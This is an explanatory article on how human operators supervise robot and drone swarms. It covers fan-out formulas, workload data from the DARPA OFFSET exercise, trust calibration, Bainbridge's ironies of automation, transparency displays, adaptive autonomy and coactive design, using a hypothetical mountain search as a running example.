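Suppose each drone works for 60 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 10 seconds. While the first drone works alone, the operator can help six others. She can therefore keep seven drones going (60/10 + 1 = 7).

She often can't start helping at once. She may have to wait for a delayed picture, or work out where the drone is and what it was doing. A second version of the formula adds this waiting time to the denominator:

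fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 10 seconds of waiting, each visit takes up 20 seconds of her time, and her fan-out falls to 60/20 + 1 = 4.

This version suits waiting that takes up the operator's time. A drone that waits in a queue while she helps another is idle, but she loses no time. Suppose she has no delays and takes on an eighth drone. Each drone now gets its turn every 80 seconds instead of every 70, and spends the extra 10 seconds idle. Each still works alone for only 60 seconds per cycle, so the average number working alone is six with either seven drones (7 × 60/70) or eight (8 × 60/80), and the eighth adds nothing to the search.

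Real robots ask for help at irregular intervals, so requests queue up before the operator reaches the calculated limit. Sycara and Lewis report that performance per robot falls smoothly as a team grows, with no sudden drop at the fan-out threshold. A fan-out of seven is therefore only a rough guide to how many robots one person can command.

The order in which the operator helps the robots also matters. In simulated urban search and rescue, Sycara and Lewis found that operators did better when robots reported their own faults, but showing the faults one at a time, in order of arrival, worked less well than listing them all. In a second experiment, where repair times varied, showing the quickest repair first led to fewer false identifications of victims than showing faults in order of arrival, and to fewer missed victims than showing the full list. Operators also seemed to repair more faults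 and mark victims sooner with the quickest repair first than with order of arrival, but these two differences narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

A robot that takes longer to fix may still need help first. A ground robot that has rolled over may take a long time to right, but it does no useful work until someone helps it, whereas a robot that can't get through a narrow gap may still be exploring on its own side. Sycara and Lewis use this comparison to explain why a model of the queue should include what is lost while each robot waits.

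### Three classes of command effort

Sycara and Lewis sort tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, n. They borrow their notation from computer science, where it describes how a program's running time grows with the size of the problem.

- Constant effort, or O(1): one action directs the whole group. The operator draws a search area, and any number of drones can divide it among themselves.
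- Proportional effort, or O(n): each robot needs its own attention and works independently of the others. If the operator sets every drone's route by hand, twice as many drones take her twice as long.
- Faster-growing effort, or O(>n): the robots depend on one another and the operator must coordinate them. When one robot pushes a corner of a box, she has to make another push the opposite corner to straighten it, and then the first robot needs her again.

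In the last class, the commander's effort can grow quickly because she has to consider combinations of robots. If any robot can get in the way of any other, she has to consider 15 pairs with six robots and 66 with twelve.

The fan-out formula fits proportional effort because it assumes that the operator attends to each robot in turn. It is misleading when one action directs the whole group. If she takes one minute to redraw the search boundary, and the swarm can then work for ten minutes before it needs a new one, the formula gives 10/1 + 1 = 11. This means she could direct at most eleven swarms, not eleven drones, whether each swarm had twelve drones or a hundred. The formula also fails when she has to coordinate robots that depend on one another, because the interaction time grows with the size of the team.

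Hussein and colleagues report studies in which people instructed a swarm as a group. Neither the number of instructions nor the workload changed significantly with the swarm's size, while controlling robots manually produced the highest workload. According to Sycara and Lewis, however, designers fix much of such a swarm's behaviour in advance, so people find it hard to change during a mission.

Most missions mix the classes. Suppose the operator in the valley spends 5 minutes of every hour on the boundary and other group orders. Each drone also sends her six pictures an hour, which take her 20 seconds each to judge. Twelve drones then take up 29 minutes of her hour. A hundred would need 205 minutes of work every hour, too much for one person. If software on the drones filtered out nine pictures in ten, a hundred drones would need 25 minutes, but this would help only if the software kept the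 picture of the walker.

### The OFFSET field exercises

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from the last exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, held at the US Army's Fort Campbell in November 2021. They belonged to a team led by Raytheon BBN and had helped to build the system they assessed.

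The swarm consisted of small ground robots and drones costing about $750 to $3,900 each. They searched a mock town for printed codes that stood for people, hazards and clues. A simulated hazard could disable a vehicle until a "medic", often another code or a radio beacon, reactivated it.

The operator, whom OFFSET called the swarm commander, worked inside a building, unable to see the vehicles, and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand. During the mission, the commander started each stage of the plan and could add further tactics, which worked like plays. The commander could let software choose suitable vehicles for a tactic, which kept the effort nearly constant however many vehicles were used, or select them one by one, which made the effort proportional to their number.

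Only two people served as commanders. Both were developers of the system who had worked on the project since October 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. One had commanded at every earlier exercise and the other at only one.

Adams and colleagues divided workload into cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical components. The commander wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a meter on the table recorded noise. Neural networks turned the readings into estimates of workload, which the researchers combined every five seconds into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate stress, fatigue and each component of workload from 1 to 7.

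Part of the score did not come from measurements. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues took an average visual value from a model of a person supervising one large drone. The noise meter worked in only five shifts, and only 22 per cent of the data points in those shifts had valid readings. The team filled the gaps with random values based on the valid readings. Speech data were also missing from several shifts.

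Because of these gaps, the score is more useful for comparing moments within a shift than for judging how close a commander was to a personal limit. The visual value is fixed, so it can't rise when a commander is struggling to follow the vehicles, yet one commander considered vision the largest part of the workload, at 35 per cent. Stress inflated the physical estimate by raising heart rate and breathing.

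The team collected measurements in twelve shifts. Because of rain, four of these took place in a hotel conference room with only virtual vehicles. Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 reached the overload threshold and none fell to the underload threshold. By this measure, the commanders were overloaded 3.1 per cent of the time, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues give 3.2 per cent, apparently because they divided by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts. One commander was overloaded in 1.7 per cent of estimates and the other in 4.8 per cent.

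The table covers six of the shifts. The vehicle numbers show what the team had available, not how many vehicles were moving at once.

| Shift in November 2021 | Commanders | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | One | 26 virtual | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| 11th, 16:30 | One | 26 virtual | 0 of 401 |
| 14th, 08:00 | One | 93 physical and 118 virtual, later 80 virtual | 12 of 2,217 (0.5%) |
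| 16th, 10:00 | One | 91 physical, later also 30 virtual | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
| 17th, 12:00 | One | Changed repeatedly; up to 125 virtual, then 81 physical and 30 virtual | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
| 18th, 13:30 | Two, one of them measured | 140 physical and 50 virtual | 0 of 1,046 |

The highest rate of overload came in a shift with only 26 virtual vehicles. In the next shift, the other commander had the same number and was never overloaded. The team did not record speech that day, and Adams and colleagues do not explain the first result, so these two shifts alone are weak evidence. But in the other shifts, too, overload did not rise steadily with the number of vehicles.

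### What caused the peaks

On 16 November, visitors came to watch, and the team wanted as many vehicles as possible moving for the first half-hour. The commander launched eight tactics from the prepared plan, sending out dozens of vehicles, and many blocked one another near the launch area. Normally the commander would have waited for the vehicles to get clear on their own, but because of the visitors, the commander began issuing new tactics to clear the way. Workload peaked at 70 a few minutes later, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked and whether those coming back had finished their work or been put out of action.

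During the 35 minutes when visitors were present, 16.2 per cent of the estimates indicated overload, compared with 4.7 per cent afterwards. Some of the difference may reflect stress, which the commander had rated at the maximum shortly before the start. But the shift's longest overload, 3 minutes and 35 seconds, came after most of the visitors had left, when the commander was again trying to work out how many vehicles were active and how many needed new batteries.

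The longest overload of the exercise, on 17 November, lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The radio network had been failing for much of the shift, and the team was restarting the system with 30 virtual vehicles. The commander created tactics and tried to issue them, but the system kept failing. About half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 virtual vehicles carrying out tactics, and the workload estimates stayed mostly in the normal range.

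The commanders' ratings would not have shown that overload, because it fell between two of the questions asked every ten minutes. Their ratings were also usually lower than the sensor estimates.

In interviews after the exercise, both commanders said that selecting individual vehicles added to their workload. One described feeling "red lined", or pushed to the limit, when unable to trust the software to choose them. It might pick physical drones when the commander wanted virtual ones, and an unexpected take-off could endanger the safety staff near the launch area. Both also said that talking with team members outside the headset forced them to switch attention. Starting the prepared plan took little work, although one commander found it tense because a wrong signal could have serious consequences.

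### Testing the claim of 100 robots

Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* went further than the research paper. It claimed that the project had deployed up to 250 vehicles at once, with a single commander for each group. The shifts with workload data do not support a figure of 250 for one person.

No single commander directed 100 physical robots at the same time in any of the measured shifts. On 16 November, the commander sent out 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. After the team added 30 virtual vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but not necessarily at the same time. The next day, a commander had more than 100 virtual vehicles under orders. Virtual vehicles always carried out their tactics and could not block one another. The largest physical swarm, on 18 November,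 had two commanders, who divided their part of the town between them and deployed 110 different vehicles, some of them virtual.

The headline also omits the people who supported the commander. They watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and ran the software that passed orders to the vehicles. Someone walked through the launch area to revive drones disabled by simulated hazards, and the experimenter relayed radio messages. A team member sometimes told the commander which tactics to issue, so the commander did not make every mission decision. An organisation using the headline to plan its staffing would need to add all these jobs.

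Completing a mission does not prove that the commander understood what the swarm was doing. Adams and colleagues measured commanders' workload, stress and fatigue, but not what they knew. One commander recalled continuing to give orders when the displayed positions were at least half a minute out of date, and said, "We were flying blind." A swarm with enough autonomy may finish its task under those conditions, but its commander could not reliably tell when it was about to do something wrong.

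The printed codes also made recognition easier than it would be in the valley, because the vehicles' software only had to read each code and look up what it stood for. Adams and colleagues accept that less reliable recognition could raise workload, and they expect that even a few live video feeds would raise it. In earlier exercises, the team found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and bandwidth was limited.

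Adams and colleagues address some of these criticisms themselves. They explain that a team member had to act as commander because of the swarm's size, the unfinished technology, the cost and the safety risks. They also call the lack of a visual measurement a clear limitation. They defend the field exercise by arguing that bad weather, failing equipment and changing missions tested the commanders in ways a laboratory could not.

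In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University interview about the paper, Adams was more cautious than the university's headline. She called the result a first step towards gathering more data, not a final solution, and noted that the exercises took place in military airspace. The number did not surprise her. She argued that people can supervise many vehicles if the vehicles recover from problems by themselves and need attention less than once every ten minutes. Such vehicles have a long neglect time in the formula.

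Two highly trained people, with good automation and a support team, directed large mixed swarms through long shifts, and their estimated workload seldom stayed high for more than a few minutes. The evidence does not show that an ordinary soldier or rescue worker could do the same alone.

A second team tested its own system, RISE, at the same exercise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the exercise as a test of whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. Testing a different system adds useful evidence, but it was not an independent repetition under new conditions because both tests took place at the same exercise.

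### Better measures than the number of robots

A more recent experiment illustrates why the same number of robots does not always produce the same workload. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the participants then named its colour and rated their workload.

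Compared with no change, people tended to report the same or lower workload when the number of drones rose by two or four between clips, and the same or higher workload when it fell by two or four. Twelve drones could therefore feel easier after ten than after fourteen. With changes of eight or more, this difference disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change makes people mentally start afresh. They treat this as support for their hypothesis that larger jumps would move workload further from the baseline, although the workload differences shrank.

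The participants watched short clips rather than commanding a swarm, so the experiment can't show how many robots one person could command in the valley search. Hunt and colleagues note that in practice software can do most of the monitoring, and operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Counting those tasks and problems is therefore more useful than counting robots.

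One useful measure is the number of decisions per minute. On 16 November, the OFFSET commander started the plan's eight tactics with very little effort. About twenty minutes later, the commander issued fourteen tactics within about a minute, and workload was in the overload range for much of the next five minutes. Testers also need to record how long each decision takes. In the valley example, twelve drones send 72 pictures an hour, which take 24 minutes to judge at 20 seconds each. If dense trees made each picture take a minute to judge, the operator would need 72 minutes to judge an hour's pictures.

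Exceptions are events that the robots cannot handle themselves and so pass to the operator, such as a blocked route, a failed link or a shape the software can't identify. Testers can record how often they occur, how long each takes to resolve and how many are waiting at once. The two longest overloads described above came from a failing network and uncertainty about the state of the vehicles. Exceptions can also increase while the number of working robots falls. If strong wind grounds half the drones in the valley, the operator may have to deal with six new problems while directing only the six remaining aircraft.

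When a situation calls for a new plan, the operator has to devise an order instead of choosing one that is ready. Adams said in the interview with Oregon State University that commanders' workload rose while they prepared a play and dropped once they had issued it, but did not visibly change when they launched a ready-made mission plan. An operator could therefore have a higher workload devising a new plan for twelve drones every ten minutes than supervising a hundred that follow one plan all afternoon.

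All three measures should cover the busiest minutes as well as the whole mission. Commanders were in overload 3.1 per cent of the time across the OFFSET shifts, but more than five times as often in the first 35 minutes of the visitors' day. Staffing based on the average would leave the operator short of help at the start of a shift like that one.

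## Trust, situation awareness and the division of work

An exception takes longer to resolve when the operator has lost track of what the drones are doing, and with a swarm she may not know that she is looking at one. Suppose three of the twelve drones leave their strips and hover in a line above a bare ridge, where nobody expects to find the walker. Her map shows the same three dots whether the drones have a fault or are working as intended. One may have a faulty position sensor, and the other two may have drifted after it because they keep a set distance from their neighbours. Or all three may be relaying messages from drones in the gorge behind the ridge, which would otherwise be out of radio contact.

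A commander has to tell aberrant behaviour from behaviour that is "optimal but quirky", as Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues put it in *Command and Control of Teams of Autonomous Systems* (2012). The best choice depends on how likely a fault is and on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability of a fault, W the search time lost if the operator leaves a fault alone, and I the time lost if she breaks up a useful relay. Waiting costs pW on average and intervening costs (1 − p)I, so she should intervene when:

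p > I / (I + W)

If W is 30 minutes and I is 10 minutes, both invented figures, the threshold is 25 per cent. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a fault, she should send the drones back to their strips, even though they are probably doing something useful. She would then lose 7 minutes on average. A display that settled the question in one minute would save her about six minutes.

### Situation awareness

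Mica Endsley's widely used definition of situation awareness, which Hussein and Abbass apply to swarms, has three levels: perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them soon. On the ridge, the operator perceives three hovering drones. She then has to work out whether they are faulty and when anyone will search the strips they left.

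A commander of a single aircraft can learn much of what she needs from its position, heading and fault report. In a swarm of twelve drones, that information is spread across all twelve, some reports arrive late, and there may be no record of why the group took up a formation. Checking each drone in turn doesn't help much, because a relay, for example, consists of the messages between drones.

People can recognise some group patterns by eye. In *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016) asked participants to pick out three behaviours against background noise. They did well with all three but recognised a swarm gathering at one point more easily than one flocking or spreading out. A search swarm spends most of its time spread out, so its usual behaviour is one of the harder ones to recognise. An operator who recognises a pattern may still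 not know its purpose, which is the operator's difficulty on the ridge.

Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, measured awareness directly. Thirty-one people used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots reach a target, marking hazards that the robots could not detect. Twice in each five-minute task, the researchers hid the screen and asked questions, such as where the robots were and how many might soon get stuck. In the second round of tasks, awareness scores correlated at −0.61 with the robots' final distance from the target, so people who knew more tended to get the robots closer. In one of the analyses, perception (−0.64) and projection (−0.60) correlated more strongly with this distance than understanding did (−0.32). These correlations don't show that awareness improved the results, since people who are quick with a tablet may do better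 at both.

Participants also rated their own awareness, and the two measures had a correlation of −0.51. A higher score means more awareness on both scales, so unless the minus sign is a misprint, people who knew more tended to rate themselves lower. Wattearachchi and colleagues instead interpret the correlation as agreement between the measures. Self-ratings had no significant correlation with performance either, so operators' confidence in their own awareness is poor evidence that they understand the swarm.

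Practice gave mixed results. Between the first and second rounds, the median distance from the target fell from 7.8 to 2.5 metres when hazards appeared at scattered places, but rose from 2.4 to 9.5 metres when the hazards moved. With a third type of hazard, which spread like a fire, the distance did not change significantly.

### Trust calibration

Hussein and Abbass use Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. This attitude is distinct from reliance, which is what the person does. Trust calibration is the match between how far an operator relies on a system and how reliable it is. Researchers call relying on it too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". Hussein and Abbass cite an experiment in which people in a simulated emergency followed a robot towards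 the exit even when it took a roundabout route.

An operator should rarely trust a swarm equally on every task. In a search, the drones may keep their spacing almost perfectly and still miss half the people under trees, so she should rely on them for spacing but check how well they search. She also gets poor feedback on whether she was right to intervene. If she breaks up a line of drones on a ridge, she never learns whether it was a useful relay, and if she leaves it alone and the search goes well, she may credit the drones with a clever solution when the cause was luck.

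In *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020), participants judged in three successive scenarios whether faulty robots were affecting a swarm. They were right 55 per cent of the time in the first scenario, 96 per cent in the second and 89 per cent in the third. The study links the growing distrust of faulty swarms to errors that accumulated as the tasks went on, though practice may also have helped participants recognise faults. Waiting would make a fault easier for an operator to recognise but would also give it more time to do damage.

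*Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020) tested a way to limit the influence of faulty robots by replacing the usual averaging among robots with a trust-weighted version. With ordinary averaging, the swarm's heading strayed by 20 to 40 degrees during an emergency response. With trust weighting, it strayed by 3 or 4 degrees, and people's trust in the swarm generally rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale. This rise counts as better calibration because the swarm also performed better, whereas the same rise after only a change in screen colours would have suggested misplaced trust.

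### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument about how automation affects operators, writing about industrial plants where people had to take over from automatic controls in abnormal conditions. She argued that designers who try to remove operators as unreliable also make errors, which can become a major source of trouble. These designers still leave people the tasks that they can't work out how to automate. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic don't you think* (2018) quotes her description of what is left to operators as "an arbitrary collection of tasks", to which the designer may have given little thought.

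The operator has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), discussing Bainbridge, points out that monitoring also requires this skill, because people without it would not know what they were looking for. Switching from watching to controlling also takes time, according to Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020). As automation improves, operators therefore intervene less often but in harder situations, and they are less prepared to do so.

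The argument about awareness applies fairly well to swarms. Hussein and Abbass cite a study by Gombolay and colleagues in which people preferred highly autonomous robot teammates but knew less about the team's actions as autonomy increased. In the volunteer study for *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios*, the operator was under less pressure while subtasks ran without help. Pressure rose when a sequence failed and the operator had to work with the language model again. The longest overloads in the OFFSET exercise also came when something had gone wrong.

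*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) found a similar pattern with a robot helper that guided a simulated swarm for the user. The helper reduced workload but, the paper warns, may have limited what people could express in unusual cases, such as when the swarm broke up, which is when an operator most needs to say something unusual.

Bainbridge's argument about skill needs more adapting to fit swarms. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on her paper, observes that she assumed people had previously done the automated work by hand. Nobody has ever flown twelve coordinated drones by hand, so swarm operators have no manual skill to lose, but they may never learn to interpret unusual formations. If a shift produces 40 unusual formations and the software explains 38 of them, the operator gets practice only on the two it could not explain.

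Taking over a swarm also differs from taking over a plant. A plant operator could in principle open the valves herself, but a swarm operator cannot fly twelve drones herself if their coordination fails. She can order them all to hover, return or stay inside a smaller boundary. These orders are few enough to rehearse, and she often has more time to give them, because nine drones can continue while she investigates three. She would lose that extra time if the same software fault affected all twelve.

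Whether swarm operators' skills fade is still unknown, because testing it would take weeks or months. Wattearachchi and colleagues' participants finished within two hours, and the robot-helper study leaves long-term adaptation and trust calibration to future research. Until researchers run longer studies, regular practice with deliberately inserted faults is an easy precaution.

### What a display should convey

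The operator could resolve the ridge case faster if the screen gave more than positions. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, describe a model of agent transparency that Jessie Chen and colleagues built on Endsley's three levels. It sets out what a person needs to know about a software agent, and later experiments treated uncertainty as a separate item. On the ridge, the four kinds of information might be:

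- Actions and plans: drones 4, 7 and 9 are holding position on the ridge.
- Reasons: they are passing on messages from two drones in the gorge.
- Expected outcome: the gorge search will end in 12 minutes, and the three strips will be finished 20 minutes late.
- Uncertainty: there is a 30 per cent chance that the gorge drones would have stayed in contact without the relay.

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in a simplified simulation of planning for air, ground and naval vehicles. In each of 24 scenarios, participants chose between two plans, one of which the software agent preferred. The evidence supported the agent's preferred plan in 63 per cent of the scenarios and the other plan in the rest. Participants saw only the plans in eight scenarios, the plans and the agent's reasons in another eight, and the plans, reasons and expected outcomes, with their uncertainty, in the remaining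 eight.

A participant who always followed the software would have been right 63 per cent of the time. One who accepted its advice in a random 63 per cent of cases would have been right only 53 per cent of the time (0.63 × 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.37), even though their acceptance rate matched the software's reliability. Good calibration therefore requires people to judge how likely the software is to be right in each case.

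In the experiment, misuse and disuse both fell when participants saw more than the plans. A general rise in trust would have reduced disuse but increased misuse, so participants must have become better at telling good advice from bad. Trust ratings rose with the fullest display, and the extra information did not increase workload or slow participants down.

Stowers and colleagues then separated uncertainty from expected outcomes. Overall, showing uncertainty improved decisions, most clearly when the participant had to reject the software's suggestion. Trust ratings did not rise significantly this time, but that is not a problem if decisions improve. Studies of a small robot accompanying an infantry squad found less benefit from showing uncertainty. In the first, showing the robot's reasons raised trust above the baseline, but adding outcomes and uncertainty did not. In the second, showing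 predictions improved awareness and trust, but adding uncertainty brought no further benefit. Barnes and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find out where, and in what format, showing uncertainty helps.

In another series of experiments, operators supervised a convoy while a software agent suggested route changes. Brief explanations of the agent's reasons reduced misuse, but unnecessary information worsened performance.

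In these experiments, an agent had worked out a plan and could report its reasons. In a decentralised swarm, each drone on the ridge could report only its own rule, such as "keep contact with both neighbours", and software at the command node would have to infer the purpose of the line, which it might get wrong. If the screen labelled every line of hovering drones a relay, the operator would be reassured even when the cause was a sensor fault, so the label should rest on separate evidence, such as the number of messages each drone has passed on. Naiseh (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, surveyed 26 swarm experts on what a swarm should be able to explain, because it was unclear whether explanations from other branches of AI would help.

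Designers also have to choose between showing the swarm as a whole and showing each robot. In *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016) found that people predicted a swarm's future state as accurately from its average position and a surrounding ellipse as from a view of every robot, but less accurately from a view of only a few leaders. An ellipse would suit the operator for most of the afternoon, but it would hide three drones hovering in its middle. Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need access to individual robots to diagnose faults. A sensible default would be to show the summary and add individual drones when they depart from their assigned work.

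### Moving tasks during the mission

Even with a good display, the operator may not have enough time for every task. Adaptive autonomy shifts tasks between her and the drones as conditions change. Hussein and Abbass call a system "adaptable" if the human makes the change, "adaptive" if the software does, and "mixed-initiative" if they share the decision. Leaving the change to the human adds work when she is already busy, but leaving it to the software takes away some of her authority. Barnes and colleagues describe a compromise in which the operator agrees before the mission on when the software may take over a task.

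*Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* (2022), by Hussein and colleagues, sets out five kinds of measurement that such software needs. In its example, ground robots search for earthquake victims. The last column of the table applies these measurements to the valley.

| Kind of indicator | Earthquake example | Valley search |
|---|---|---|
| Mission performance | Rate of collecting victims; time per subtask | Area searched per hour |
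| Interaction | Change in performance after an intervention | Area searched before and after an order |
| Mission complexity | Requests for help from the robots | Pictures waiting for judgement |
| Swarm automation level | Stragglers and collisions | Drones away from their strips |
| Human state | Cognitive workload | Workload estimated from heart rate and response time |

In the earthquake example, the robots plan their own paths while the human sets priorities and identifies victims. When the robots enter a narrow corridor, the collection rate falls, but that alone doesn't show whether the human or the robots are having trouble. Collisions, stragglers and requests for help also increase, which indicates that the problem is with the robots, so the software gives path planning to the human and performance improves. Once the robots are through the corridor, the human's workload exceeds a safe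 level, and the software returns path planning to the robots. Hussein and colleagues worked through this example only as an illustration and left testing to later work.

The valley search can follow the same steps. Late in the afternoon, sunlight warms the rocks, and each drone sends 18 pictures an hour instead of 6. At 20 seconds each, the operator would need 72 minutes to judge the 216 pictures that arrive every hour. The software detects that the queue is growing, answers are slower and the drones are covering less ground because they circle while they wait. All twelve drones are still in their strips, so the software infers that the operator is overloaded and the swarm is working properly. It has the drones screen each picture first and discard shapes that resemble warm rock. That leaves the operator 72 pictures an hour, or 24 minutes of work. Over the next 15 minutes, the queue empties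 and the drones cover more ground, so the software keeps the arrangement.

The same transfer can harm her awareness. Suppose most of the discarded pictures come from one slope, so she has seen almost nothing of it for an hour when the three drones settle on the ridge above. She doesn't know that mist has formed there or that two drones have been losing radio contact. Her workload is low, the queue is empty and the drones are covering plenty of ground, so all the measurements that led the software to keep the arrangement still look good. But she is less able to judge the line on the ridge than she was at noon.

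Hussein and colleagues recognise that too little work can reduce awareness, and they suggest giving the human more to do when attention lapses. But she may be paying close attention to the screen and still know nothing about a slope that the software has stopped showing her. A better check of her awareness would be to ask her an occasional short question, such as which drones are nearest the gorge, and compare her answer with the data.

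The software could also show her a random sample of the pictures the drones discard. Checking one in twelve of the 144 discarded pictures would take her 4 minutes an hour. If the drones had wrongly discarded 14 of them, she would have about a 72 per cent chance of seeing at least one of those 14. The sample would probably miss a single discarded picture of the walker, so she could use it to check the filter but would still need a good filter.

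Frequent transfers can take up the commander's time. Hussein and colleagues cite a finding that people may need up to 7 seconds to recover their awareness of a task after switching to it. If the software moved a task every minute, she could lose more than a tenth of her time. Workload may also stay high after a task has moved, as it did after small cuts in swarm size in Hunt and colleagues' experiment. Software that measures workload too soon would then record a useful transfer as a failure. Hunt and colleagues recommend increasing a swarm in small steps and reducing it in large ones.

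Sensors on the operator may improve the first step. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) tested adaptive automation on a NASA set of simultaneous tasks, without a swarm. Participants gave a learning agent that used physiological data better ratings than two alternatives for trust, workload and smoothness of teamwork. These ratings describe how the help felt and do not show whether people trusted the agent at the right moments. Hussein and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell workload, attention and fatigue apart using physiological data outside the laboratory.

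### A ladder of trust

Software that reassigns a task also has to choose which team member gets it. In *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) propose that each team member keep a trust score for every other member and raise or lower it with experience. The score combines capability (whether the member can do the task now), predictability (how likely it is to succeed) and integrity (whether it stays within the team's goals and its legal and ethical limits). If the member best equipped for a task has a low score with its teammates, the task could go to the next best.

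In the valley, drone 7 might be the natural relay because it has the strongest radio, but if it has twice reported the wrong position, its neighbours could give the job to drone 9. The ridge example shows a difficulty with this scheme, because Baber and colleagues first define predictability as the chance of success but later describe it as knowing what a teammate is doing. A strange but successful relay should raise a drone's score under the first definition but lower it under the second. Scoring by the second definition would gradually lead the team to stop using its most inventive solutions.

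Baber and colleagues illustrated the ladder with four simulated agents in a maze, without human participants. It is also unclear how quickly scores should change. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), simulated humans kept trusting an unreliable robot despite repeated failures. The gap between trust and performance reached 33.20, compared with 8.93 when the workload was high but the robot stayed reliable. Because the simulated humans followed programmed rules, these results only hint at how real people would behave.

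### Coactive design

Coactive design, which Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2014, starts from how the parties depend on each other. By contrast, asking who is better at a task suggests that one party does it and the other stays out. Designers use coactive design's central tool, interdependence analysis, to break a mission into tasks and identify who could perform each one and who could support them. They then work out what each party must be able to observe and predict about the other, and what it must be able to direct the other to do.

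The table gives two tasks from the valley.

| Task | Party | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a warm shape | Operator | The picture, its position and the drone's battery level | How long the drone can keep circling | Dismiss the shape or send the ground team |
| Judge a warm shape | Swarm | Whether she has answered | Whether an answer will come before the battery runs low | Move an urgent picture up her queue |
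| Hold a relay on the ridge | Operator | Messages passing through each drone | When the relay will end and who will cover the strips | Confirm the relay or release the drones |
| Hold a relay on the ridge | Swarm | Signal strength in the gorge, and any order from her | When contact would fail without the relay | Alert her and ask neighbours to take the strips |

Each cell gives the designer a requirement. The operator can't predict how long a drone will circle unless its battery level appears beside the picture. A map of positions alone doesn't meet the requirements in the third row because it doesn't show messages. To meet those in the last row, the drones must report a relay to her when they form it, so that she doesn't have to notice three dots on a ridge and work out what they are.

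Drake, Gatlin and colleagues (2022), in *USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft*, used the method at the US Naval Postgraduate School to plan how a crewed aircraft would work with drones it launched. They broke a reconnaissance mission into tasks such as observing, assessing and reporting, compared two team arrangements for each task, and derived system requirements from the resulting tables.

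Baber and colleagues add scores to the method. A member scores 3 points for a task it can do without help, 2 if it can do the task unreliably, 1 if it needs support for part of it, and 0 if it can't do it. In their maze, an agent that collected tokens and a general-purpose agent each totalled 9 points, although the general-purpose agent could not collect tokens. A designer should therefore compare the scores task by task and ignore the totals.

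Interdependence analysis covers only the tasks somebody thought to include. If the engineers had never seen drones form a relay on a ridge, the table would have no row for it. They can prepare for unforeseen behavior like this by adding a general row for drones that leave their strips without an order. In that row, the operator must be able to see what each drone is sending and receiving, learn its estimated return time, and call back one drone without disturbing the others.

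## Testing the human and the swarm together

The drones and the operator can each pass a separate test and still fail when they work together. Testing them together may expose a dependency that the designers overlooked and so left out of an interdependence table.

### A failure that separate tests miss

Suppose engineers test the search drones' detection software on recorded footage. It picks out 98 of 100 people, and the engineers accept many false alarms in return. They then show the operator one picture at a time. She judges 98 in 100 correctly and takes 20 seconds over each. The two tests miss the backlog that builds up over the valley, where the software sends her 300 pictures an hour and she can judge only 180. If the walker's picture arrives after an hour, 120 pictures are already waiting, and if she works in order of arrival, she will reach it 40 minutes later.

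Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and its partners faced this problem in the Subterranean Challenge, a DARPA competition in which robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as ropes, backpacks and mannequins representing survivors. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) explain that the team had to tolerate many false alarms from the detectors to find enough of the objects, but that so many reports from several robots would have overwhelmed the operator. For the final, the team had the robots track detected objects themselves, which greatly reduced the number of reports without making the detectors less sensitive.

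### Three versions of the same mission

A sound test compares three versions of each mission: the swarm alone, a person with simple controls (such as a waypoint for each drone), and the full team. If the full team does better than the swarm alone, the person contributes something. If it also does better than the person with simple controls, the swarm's coordination or the interface contributes something. Without the swarm-alone version, an operator who makes the swarm perform worse can still look useful. Participants made it perform worse on open ground when Kolling and colleagues compared two control methods, selection and beacons.

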